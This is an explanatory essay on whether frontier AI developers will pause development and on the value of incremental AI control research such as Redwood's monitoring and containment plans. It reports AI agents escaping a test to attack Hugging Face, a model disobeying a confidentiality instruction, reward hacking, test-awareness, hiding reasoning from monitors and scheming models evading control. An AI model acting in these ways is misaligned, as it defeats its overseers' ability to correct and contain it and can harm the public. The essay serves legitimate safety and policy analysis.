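# Whether frontier AI developers will take drastic safety measures, and what incremental control research is worth

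## What drastic measures and incremental research are

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three have published policies for handling dangerous models, and by 2024 each policy included some promise to pause deployment or development if the right safeguards were not ready, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company that keeps such a promise by halting a big training run or withholding a finished model may lose revenue, research speed and some of its time lead over its nearest rival, which is usually counted in months.

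A drastic measure is a safety step that requires a developer to give up a lot of any of these. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether developers will take such measures when it matters, and their views affect what they choose to work on. A lot of safety work is incremental research, which lowers risk gradually without requiring the company to give up much or change its plans. The value of that work depends partly on what the company would do without it.

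### How developers make a frontier model, and where they can stop

A frontier model is a neural network, essentially a huge set of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts until the network does well at its tasks. The first expensive stage is pretraining, in which the network learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

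The next stage is post-training, above all reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward reflects human preferences for some tasks, while for mathematics and code it can depend on whether the answer is correct. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when in use, so a pause in reinforcement learning would slow progress more now than it would have a few years ago. Reinforcement learning is also prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended and often risky way to earn a higher reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to other developers on reward hacking, which includes penalising models that try to exploit their test environments.

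The developer then puts the model to work in-house. This internal deployment can begin long before the public sees the model. OpenAI's staff can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, the company's Slack and its code, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic's Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Outsiders can see little of this. When a released product misbehaves in public, the company often fixes it under pressure, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that no such pressure exists for a model that only employees use.

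Release is the last stage. Most leading developers give customers access to the model through a website or programming interface that they can shut off. Some publish the weights, which nobody can take back afterward.

A developer can decline to start a pretraining run, halt reinforcement learning partway, keep a trained model away from its own staff, or hold back the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves on. The obstacle is giving the order to stop and keeping to it while rivals continue training, rather than the mechanics of stopping. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a control that cuts off further model outputs in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order.

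The point the developer picks matters because delaying a release does nothing about the danger from models that haven't been released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models behind that attack were versions that had never been available to the public.

### A scale of measures

"Pausing" can mean steps with wildly different price tags, so it helps to put them in rough order of cost.

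Added monitoring takes a modest amount of extra computing power, but most work goes on as before. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to many more of its models' actions. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work takes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

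Delaying a release costs a developer sales. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's researchers may still have access to the model during such a delay, so research need not slow down much.

Restricting internal use takes the model away from the developer's own staff too. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, until it could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. When a company's models write much of its code, losing the best one slows nearly all its other work.

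Pausing a training run delays the next model as well as the current one. That same summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

The most drastic measure is to end frontier development, and the only example is hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

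The order is only rough, since delaying a release by a year would set a company back far more than a week without training. The same measure could also be drastic for one company and minor for another, depending on how much lead each has. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a leading company with between two and nine months of lead to spend on safety. If a two-week pause shortened that lead by a full two weeks, it would use up nearly a quarter of a two-month lead, but only about a twentieth of a nine-month lead.

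Developers also talk about "pacing", which falls somewhere in the middle of the scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that the company has done so. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

### Misalignment, scheming and the two kinds of research

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Misalignment can be fairly mundane. For example, Transformer reported that an unreleased OpenAI model posted its benchmark results publicly although the company had told it to keep them private, and that OpenAI pulled the model back over this and other incidents.

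Scheming is narrower than misalignment and more worrying, because the model deliberately hides its misaligned aims in order to act on them later. A model that exploits a loophole in a test is misaligned, but it is scheming only if it conceals its aims and waits for a better chance. The distinction matters for testing because a scheming model has good reason to behave well in a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

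Alignment research tries to give models the intended aims in the first place. In an essay summarised by Diario TI in *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, splits the task into aligning goals and aligning values. A model with aligned goals correctly does what it is told. A model with aligned values keeps to principles compatible with human interests, even in new or hostile situations. Incremental alignment research might resemble a procedure that researchers at Anthropic have described. They audit a model several times during training, and if they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later part of the training and try again. They change plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable only if they keep failing in the same way. Everything before that last step fits inside an ordinary development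 schedule.

AI control means using safeguards meant to prevent disaster even if alignment has failed and the model works against them. Banks similarly audit their tellers without accusing any of them of theft. The safeguards include monitoring what a model does and limiting what it can reach. Proponents of control think developers could put adequate safeguards on the first very useful systems without any fundamental research breakthrough. John Wentworth (2025) quotes this claim in *The Case Against AI Control Research* before arguing against the whole programme.

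Much control research comes from Redwood Research. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become drastically more pessimistic about how many things AI companies have the time or appetite to do, and this pessimism shapes the research. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes incremental research under about the tightest limits anyone has proposed. In its scenario, ten worried employees work at a company that does not take misalignment seriously, with perhaps 3% of its computing power. They can introduce only measures that don't make other people's work harder, because the company will undo any that do.

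### If-then commitments

Developers have bound themselves to more demanding steps mainly through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives an example. If a model could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer must make sure that even determined users cannot get that advice from it, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development earlier, once warning signs appeared.

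Nobody can test for such a capability directly, since the real experiment would involve making the weapon. Developers use easier tasks instead. A model that does badly on simple questions about biology and chemistry is unlikely to be much use as an expert adviser. If it does well, it may or may not be dangerous, and a careful developer acts at that point to leave a safety margin. These commitments appeal partly because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both agree to them. The second group thinks the promise will require little beyond the testing.

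Developers set out their if-then commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for and responding to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example, and twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The framework then required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP story published by ARY News.

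These documents were never meant to be final. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. That seems sensible when the risks are so poorly understood, but it also makes the promises awkward to rely on. When a company changes a promise, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the company has learned something or is no longer willing to keep it.

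### The medium term

Arguments about control research mostly concern what is here called the medium term, when models can do much of a developer's research but are not yet far beyond human ability. Wentworth makes the same distinction between early AI, "probably human-ish level", and the much stronger systems that might follow, usually called superintelligence. Before the medium term, models are too weak for scheming to be much of a threat. After it, safeguards designed for roughly human-level systems may not hold.

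There is a good case that the medium term has begun. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that reasoning models can already carry out research projects. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think the medium term could be short. It also makes internal deployment riskier, because a misaligned model that helps write its successor's code could tamper with it.

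### How the two questions depend on each other

If a developer discovers during this period that its best model is scheming, the kind of research that was worth doing beforehand depends largely on whether the developer then stops using the model.

| | The developer will stop on seeing danger | The developer will not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Research that reveals danger** (capability tests, audits, catching a model in the act) | Worth most. A clear finding sets off the stop. | Worth little directly. It may still sway staff, governments or the public. |
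| **Research that makes continued use safer** (monitoring, limits on access) | Worth something. It covers dangers that nobody has found yet. | Worth most. It may be the only protection there is. |

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* sets out a "catch-then-shut-down" plan, in which a company that catches its model trying to escape stops using it, and calls it plausible that developers will adopt this as policy. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, covers more pessimistic cases, in which the company does not shut the model down. In the most extreme case, proof of scheming "has no direct value" because the company carries on regardless.

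Real research can fit more than one row. A monitoring system that limits the damage a model can do will also sometimes catch it misbehaving, which provides evidence of risk. Shlegeris would have the ten worried employees gather such evidence even at a company that shows no sign of stopping, in the hope that it will create some willingness to act. The columns aren't sharply divided either. Redwood thinks a developer that keeps a scheming model running might still put a much larger share of its resources into containing it, and most of the measures on the scale fall between doing that and shutting the model down.

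## The developers' case for staying at the frontier and slowing when needed

Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as companies that would stop if they saw danger. Their leaders also argue that, until then, a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. Amodei makes this argument most fully in his essays of September and November 2026. OpenAI's leaders write more about where the whole field should stop than about why their company should be at the frontier.

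### Risk as something developers choose

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers do, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether a terrorist can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how thoroughly the developer tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the company trained it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built models should also be some of the best defences against badly built ones. Amodei accepts that the risk can never be zero, but thinks the right choices can make it "very small".

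On this view, delay also does harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Not building the technology would mean either losing such benefits or leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and accepts much of it. He agrees that careless developers can make things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. But he complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody yet knows how to align a system much smarter than its makers, the risk could depend heavily on developers' choices and still be large under the best choice available.

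### The race to the top

Amodei also claims that a careful company improves its rivals by showing that a responsible practice is workable, after which market pressure pushes them to adopt it. He calls this the "race to the top", and stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry.

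Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access close to an employee's, make a good test case for a race to the top. Anthropic committed to letting them in when the September essay came out. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced OpenAI would do the same, which is about as quickly as one could expect a competitor to follow. However, Mowshowitz finds that the developers have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

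The bigger problem is that a company has to race in order to lead by example. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practice and one toward superintelligence. If even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", as he thinks, the improvement in practice doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can still improve its rivals' practices, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while speeding up the field less.

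Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much safer Anthropic makes its rivals and how much it speeds them up. Amodei's evidence is mostly that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That is decent evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the field as a whole is safer with Anthropic in it.

### What a lone pause would hand over

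The same reasoning makes pausing alone look like a mistake. If a careful company stops while its rivals keep training, the most capable models will soon come from less careful companies, and the company that stopped will have less influence over recruits, customers and lawmakers. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier developers, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

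This premise holds only if a rival is close enough to take the lead before the pause ends, so it is a much stronger argument against long pauses than short ones.

The case for staying at the frontier also assumes that the rival would keep going if the company stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, which relies on rivals copying a leading company. Amodei could fairly answer that rivals will copy a company in letting in a few evaluators but not in halting a training run, which is a far greater sacrifice. But then the race to the top works worst for drastic measures, where it would matter most.

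For this to work, the rival's progress also can't depend too much on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this for China, the rival that Amodei worries about most. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. If the United States limited computing power or automated research, it would lose a sizable part of its lead, though probably not all of it. These are rough estimates, and they apply less well to two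 American companies that are nearly level.

Finally, the rival has to be less careful by enough to matter. This is easier to believe of some companies than others. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. That seems like good advice, but it weakens the case that the world would be much worse off with OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic.

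Amodei rejects a full stop because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons involves rivals. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the obstacle is coordination, and it makes sense to work on that. Otherwise, rivals are not his main reason for carrying on, and his case rests on his confidence that AI can be built safely.

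### Slowing down together

Amodei proposes that all the leading companies slow down without stopping. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that if companies spent even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

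Amodei changed his mind about the need to slow down because of AI's growing part in building its own successors and the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents went after targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

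His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each developer admits embedded evaluators so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The November essay adds principles for legislation.

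Employees had asked for something more modest in July, in *Pacing the Frontier*. The version with 1,171 signatures lists Amodei, Pachocki, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief AI scientist) among its signatories. The signatories believe automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down.

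The employees who signed the open letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this partly explains why so many could sign. Someone who thought it was too early to slow down could still want the option. Anthropic had taken the same position in June, when it said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The letter is strong evidence that many people inside these companies are worried, but weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because signing required very little of the employees.

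The plan also needs governments, and their first response was poor. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The response had improved somewhat by November, when Amodei could point to an incident hotline between the United States and China and to a White House accord that backed steps similar to embedded evaluators. Some agreements between companies would still be legally difficult, because competitors that jointly limit output can look like a cartel.

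A more awkward objection is that Anthropic's own prospectus for its stock market listing says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Mowshowitz highlights this line in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers would probably want such a disclaimer whatever the company intended, because investors can sue over statements that turn out to be false. Still, it means nobody should read the September essay as a schedule. Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, so it has not treated pacing purely as advice for others.

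### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Altman did not sign the July letter, but he said something similar on a podcast that week. ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) quotes him as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. He added that companies would have to do it without appearing to collude or to write regulation to suit themselves. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he endorsed Amodei's call in September.

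OpenAI's policy for now is to slow down alone when it thinks it must, while asking for rules that would bind everyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It did so without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that the more cautious companies don't lose out.

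They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also propose that developers have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

The first of these goes further than Amodei's argument, because Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so building it carefully would not be enough. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he expects monitoring and alignment to set the pace in the near term. After that, he thinks, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

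### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

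perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8, which is the model's perplexity. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and one that was always certain and right would score 1, the theoretical minimum (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, 2026). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, the first two models would score about 1.04 and 0.69.

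Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on November 22 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models scoring below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

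He also thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

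Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks and limits on computing power. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Limits on computing power don't account for improvements in efficiency. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less.

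Scores are hard to compare between companies, though, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. The proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters.

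### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity). OpenAI's disclosure had drawn one from its main rival in 12 days, which is a point in favour of the race to the top, though this time OpenAI set the example. The charts also showed outsiders three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. 凤凰网 reports that the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

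But Kaplan doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, next to their scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
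| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's curve, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

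Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure once it became a limit. A limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, which risks reward hacking.

These are good objections to a limit based only on perplexity, but Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and had proposed using it with other measurements. His main fear is a sudden run of breakthroughs in pretraining, and perplexity would register those. Kaplan would rather combine several approaches:

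- capability benchmarks taken after all training is complete
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- embedded outside auditors
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one

This list covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but it leaves more to a company's judgement, which makes it harder for rivals to tell whether the company has crossed a line.

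### Knowing when to stop

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that it cannot build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would discover this if it were true, or why he would then stop. This objection is probably the hardest for the companies to answer, since some of the best evidence for it comes from their own chief scientists.

Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls, the main methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it in their chain of thought. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when asked to. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fall as models get larger, from 3.19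 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The larger models may be better aligned, but they may also be better at spotting tests, and Kaplan warns that this awareness complicates the result.

He still thinks monitoring can help. If developers strengthen their monitoring models as the models being monitored get stronger, they can keep catching specific kinds of misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. Such monitoring would reveal a model that misbehaves often, but it is less reassuring about a scheming model that waits for a better chance.

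Embedded evaluators could help with a different failure, in which a company has the evidence but does not want to believe it. But in Amodei's plan they check, report and help assess, so the company still decides whether to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's delayed training run, saying that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead.

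If-then commitments at least specify the capability that should trigger a response. Altman and Brockman's statement that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control does not specify a trigger, and neither does Amodei's "we would stop". If test results were ambiguous, a company's leaders could sincerely believe either statement and still keep training.

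## The case for cheap safety work at developers that will not stop

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research are much less hopeful about what developers will do. They expect some companies to keep training and using their models even after seeing good evidence of danger. They also think a few employees with a small budget could make such a company considerably safer, and that researchers should prepare the tools for those employees now.

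### Why catching a model might not stop anyone

Shlegeris doubts that a company would shut down a model it caught trying to escape. He complained to 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many people want to measure misalignment risk but have no good answer to what happens next. If they find very little risk, the company carries on. If they find a lot, they seem to be counting on a long pause, which he considers extremely implausible.

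The evidence about whether a model is scheming will probably be unclear. Shlegeris would be surprised if anyone could get the probability of scheming below 5% for the first really dangerous models. He sees several reasons a company might use such a model anyway, although people have often talked as if a 5% chance were enough to rule that out. Its competitors may be more careless, international talks may have failed, or other AIs may already have escaped. In any of these cases, giving up its best model unilaterally could also be dangerous. Amodei uses much the same reasoning to explain why a careful company should stay at the frontier. Shlegeris concludes instead that someone should work out how to use a model that may be scheming.

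Catching a model trying to escape would clear up the uncertainty about misalignment, but perhaps only for people already worried. Shlegeris said in the same interview that he would have put the chance of misalignment at about 30% beforehand, so becoming certain would only roughly triple his estimate. Someone who started at one in a thousand ought to be shocked, but he expects most such people to shrug and say that AIs do weird things sometimes. A rival company might claim that the developer, or one alarmed employee there, had rigged the training to produce the escape attempt. Such rigging would be easy to do, and the claim would be very hard to disprove. Embedded evaluators would make the claim less convincing if they could check how the developer had trained the model.

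OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack suggest that Shlegeris is a bit too gloomy, at least about short stops. But he is mainly worried about a company that would have to give up its best model for a long time, and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning is only weak evidence of what that company would do.

He also thinks catching a model trying to escape is useful even if the company keeps using it. The company might reasonably feel safer than it did before the attempt, he says, because the attempt failed, staff can study how close it came to working, and the record of it will help them recognise the next one. This only applies to a company that was already worried, since one that had thought its model was harmless should feel much less safe.

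### Four regimes of caution

*Ten people on the inside* divides developers into four regimes, according to how careful they are willing and able to be.

The safety-case regime is the most careful. It is named after the structured argument a developer would make that its system was safe enough to use. Shlegeris usually takes "safe enough" to mean a less than 1% chance that the company's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and a less than 5% chance even if the model is trying hard to defeat the safeguards. If a model escapes only when it tries to, safeguards that just meet the 5% limit also meet the 1% limit as long as the model has a less than 20% chance of trying. At Shlegeris's figure of 30%, the same safeguards would leave a 1.5% chance of escape, so the company would need better ones. He considers this standard useful to think about but doubts that competing companies will hold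 themselves to it.

In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company wants to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at putting safeguards in place and unwilling to make much effort. In the last regime, the developer is in an existential war with a hostile country or with AIs, and losing to that enemy would be at least as bad as losing to its own AI. Shlegeris thinks people in that position should be much more willing to take risks.

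Anthropic and OpenAI describe themselves as something like rushed but reasonable. Shlegeris thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a big lead, and he wants more of it to cover unreasonable developers. He thinks that if very capable AI arrives soon, some of the companies competing to build it will probably be unreasonable. A single unreasonable company could also be well ahead of everyone else.

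### What ten people could do

The company in Shlegeris's scenario at least talks about AI risk occasionally. Its ten worried employees have some freedom because the company, like many startups, lets people work on whatever they think needs doing. But they have little political capital, so it has to be easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them.

This restricts which safeguards they can build more than how sophisticated those safeguards can be. Anything closely tied to other people's work has to be very simple, but a system that only the ten have to operate can be as complicated as they like. Shlegeris says thinking this through has made him more excited about control techniques that keep most of the complexity within one team.

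The ten have the same three options as a responsible company would, with far fewer people to pursue them:

- gather concrete evidence of risk, to make the company and others more willing to act
- put safeguards in place that make an escape or another disaster less likely
- do alignment research, with the goal of producing a model they would be as comfortable as possible deferring to

The last of these makes sense even for people who distrust the company's models. If AI is doing research faster than ten people can check it, they will have to rely on its judgement, so it would be better if that judgement were trustworthy.

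The ten may have trouble gathering evidence. A commenter on the post pointed out that a very irresponsible company might stop them from publishing their findings, or from doing the research at all. The commenter thought it might also distrust research done elsewhere, and wasn't sure which problem was worse. Another commenter suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. These could get the evidence out, but the company might then stop tolerating the ten, and all their other work depends on that tolerance.

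Shlegeris thinks ten people are much better than none because most of what needs doing is not very difficult. He told 80,000 Hours that five years earlier he had thought misalignment in AIs able to replace AI researchers was a really hard problem. By 2025 he had come to think that a list of about 40 things, none of which seemed that hard, would probably deal with most of it. If he is right, the scarce resource is people who will put known safeguards in place, and the first few make the most difference because without them nobody would do the work. For example, he thinks a team of ten well-placed people could investigate what the company's AI agents have been doing and look for signs of an escape attempt, without much computing power.

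They could also make outsiders more effective. Asking a company to let an existing team do its job is easier than asking it to start caring about misalignment. And if a regulator or industry body proposes a set of safeguards, the company's representative will want to know whether the company could comply. Shlegeris imagines the company signing because someone on its small control team has said he knows how to do that part.

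The case depends heavily on the list of 40 things. Shlegeris means the list for AIs that could roughly replace human researchers, and Wentworth objects that the main danger comes from the much stronger systems that follow. Even for the earlier systems, "not that hard" is a judgement about the technical work, and the ten people also have to get that work done inside a company that doesn't want them to inconvenience anyone.

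### Research made for export

During the risky period, far more people worried about catastrophe will work outside the careless company than inside it, some at rival developers and others at independent organisations. Shlegeris wants them to produce research that the ten insiders can use, and his advice depends on the companies' situations.

If one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, he thinks the responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt over reducing risk from their own models. If several companies are roughly level and only some are careless, worried staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a disaster there, since people at other companies can do research for the public benefit just as well.

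This gives a company in second place a way to do good without trying to overtake the leader. It resembles Amodei's race to the top, except that the careless company adopts a safeguard because it is cheap and already works, even if recruits and customers don't demand it.

But the responsible company has to recognise that it is behind and act accordingly. One commenter found it very hard to imagine any AI company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. The commenter added that it may be hard to tell who is ahead, because companies keep important information about their capabilities private. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make this a little easier to judge. The leader also needs someone willing to implement the research others send it, so exportable research is worth much more if the ten people already work there.

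### Plans A to E

In October 2025, Greenblatt placed scenarios like this one within a range of five plans, from one for a world that is trying very hard to avoid an AI takeover to one for a world that is barely trying. Each successive plan assumes less political will and less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
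| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead for focused safety work |
| C | The leading company | A lead of 2 to 9 months, spent on misalignment |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power, but no slowdown |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated safety work |

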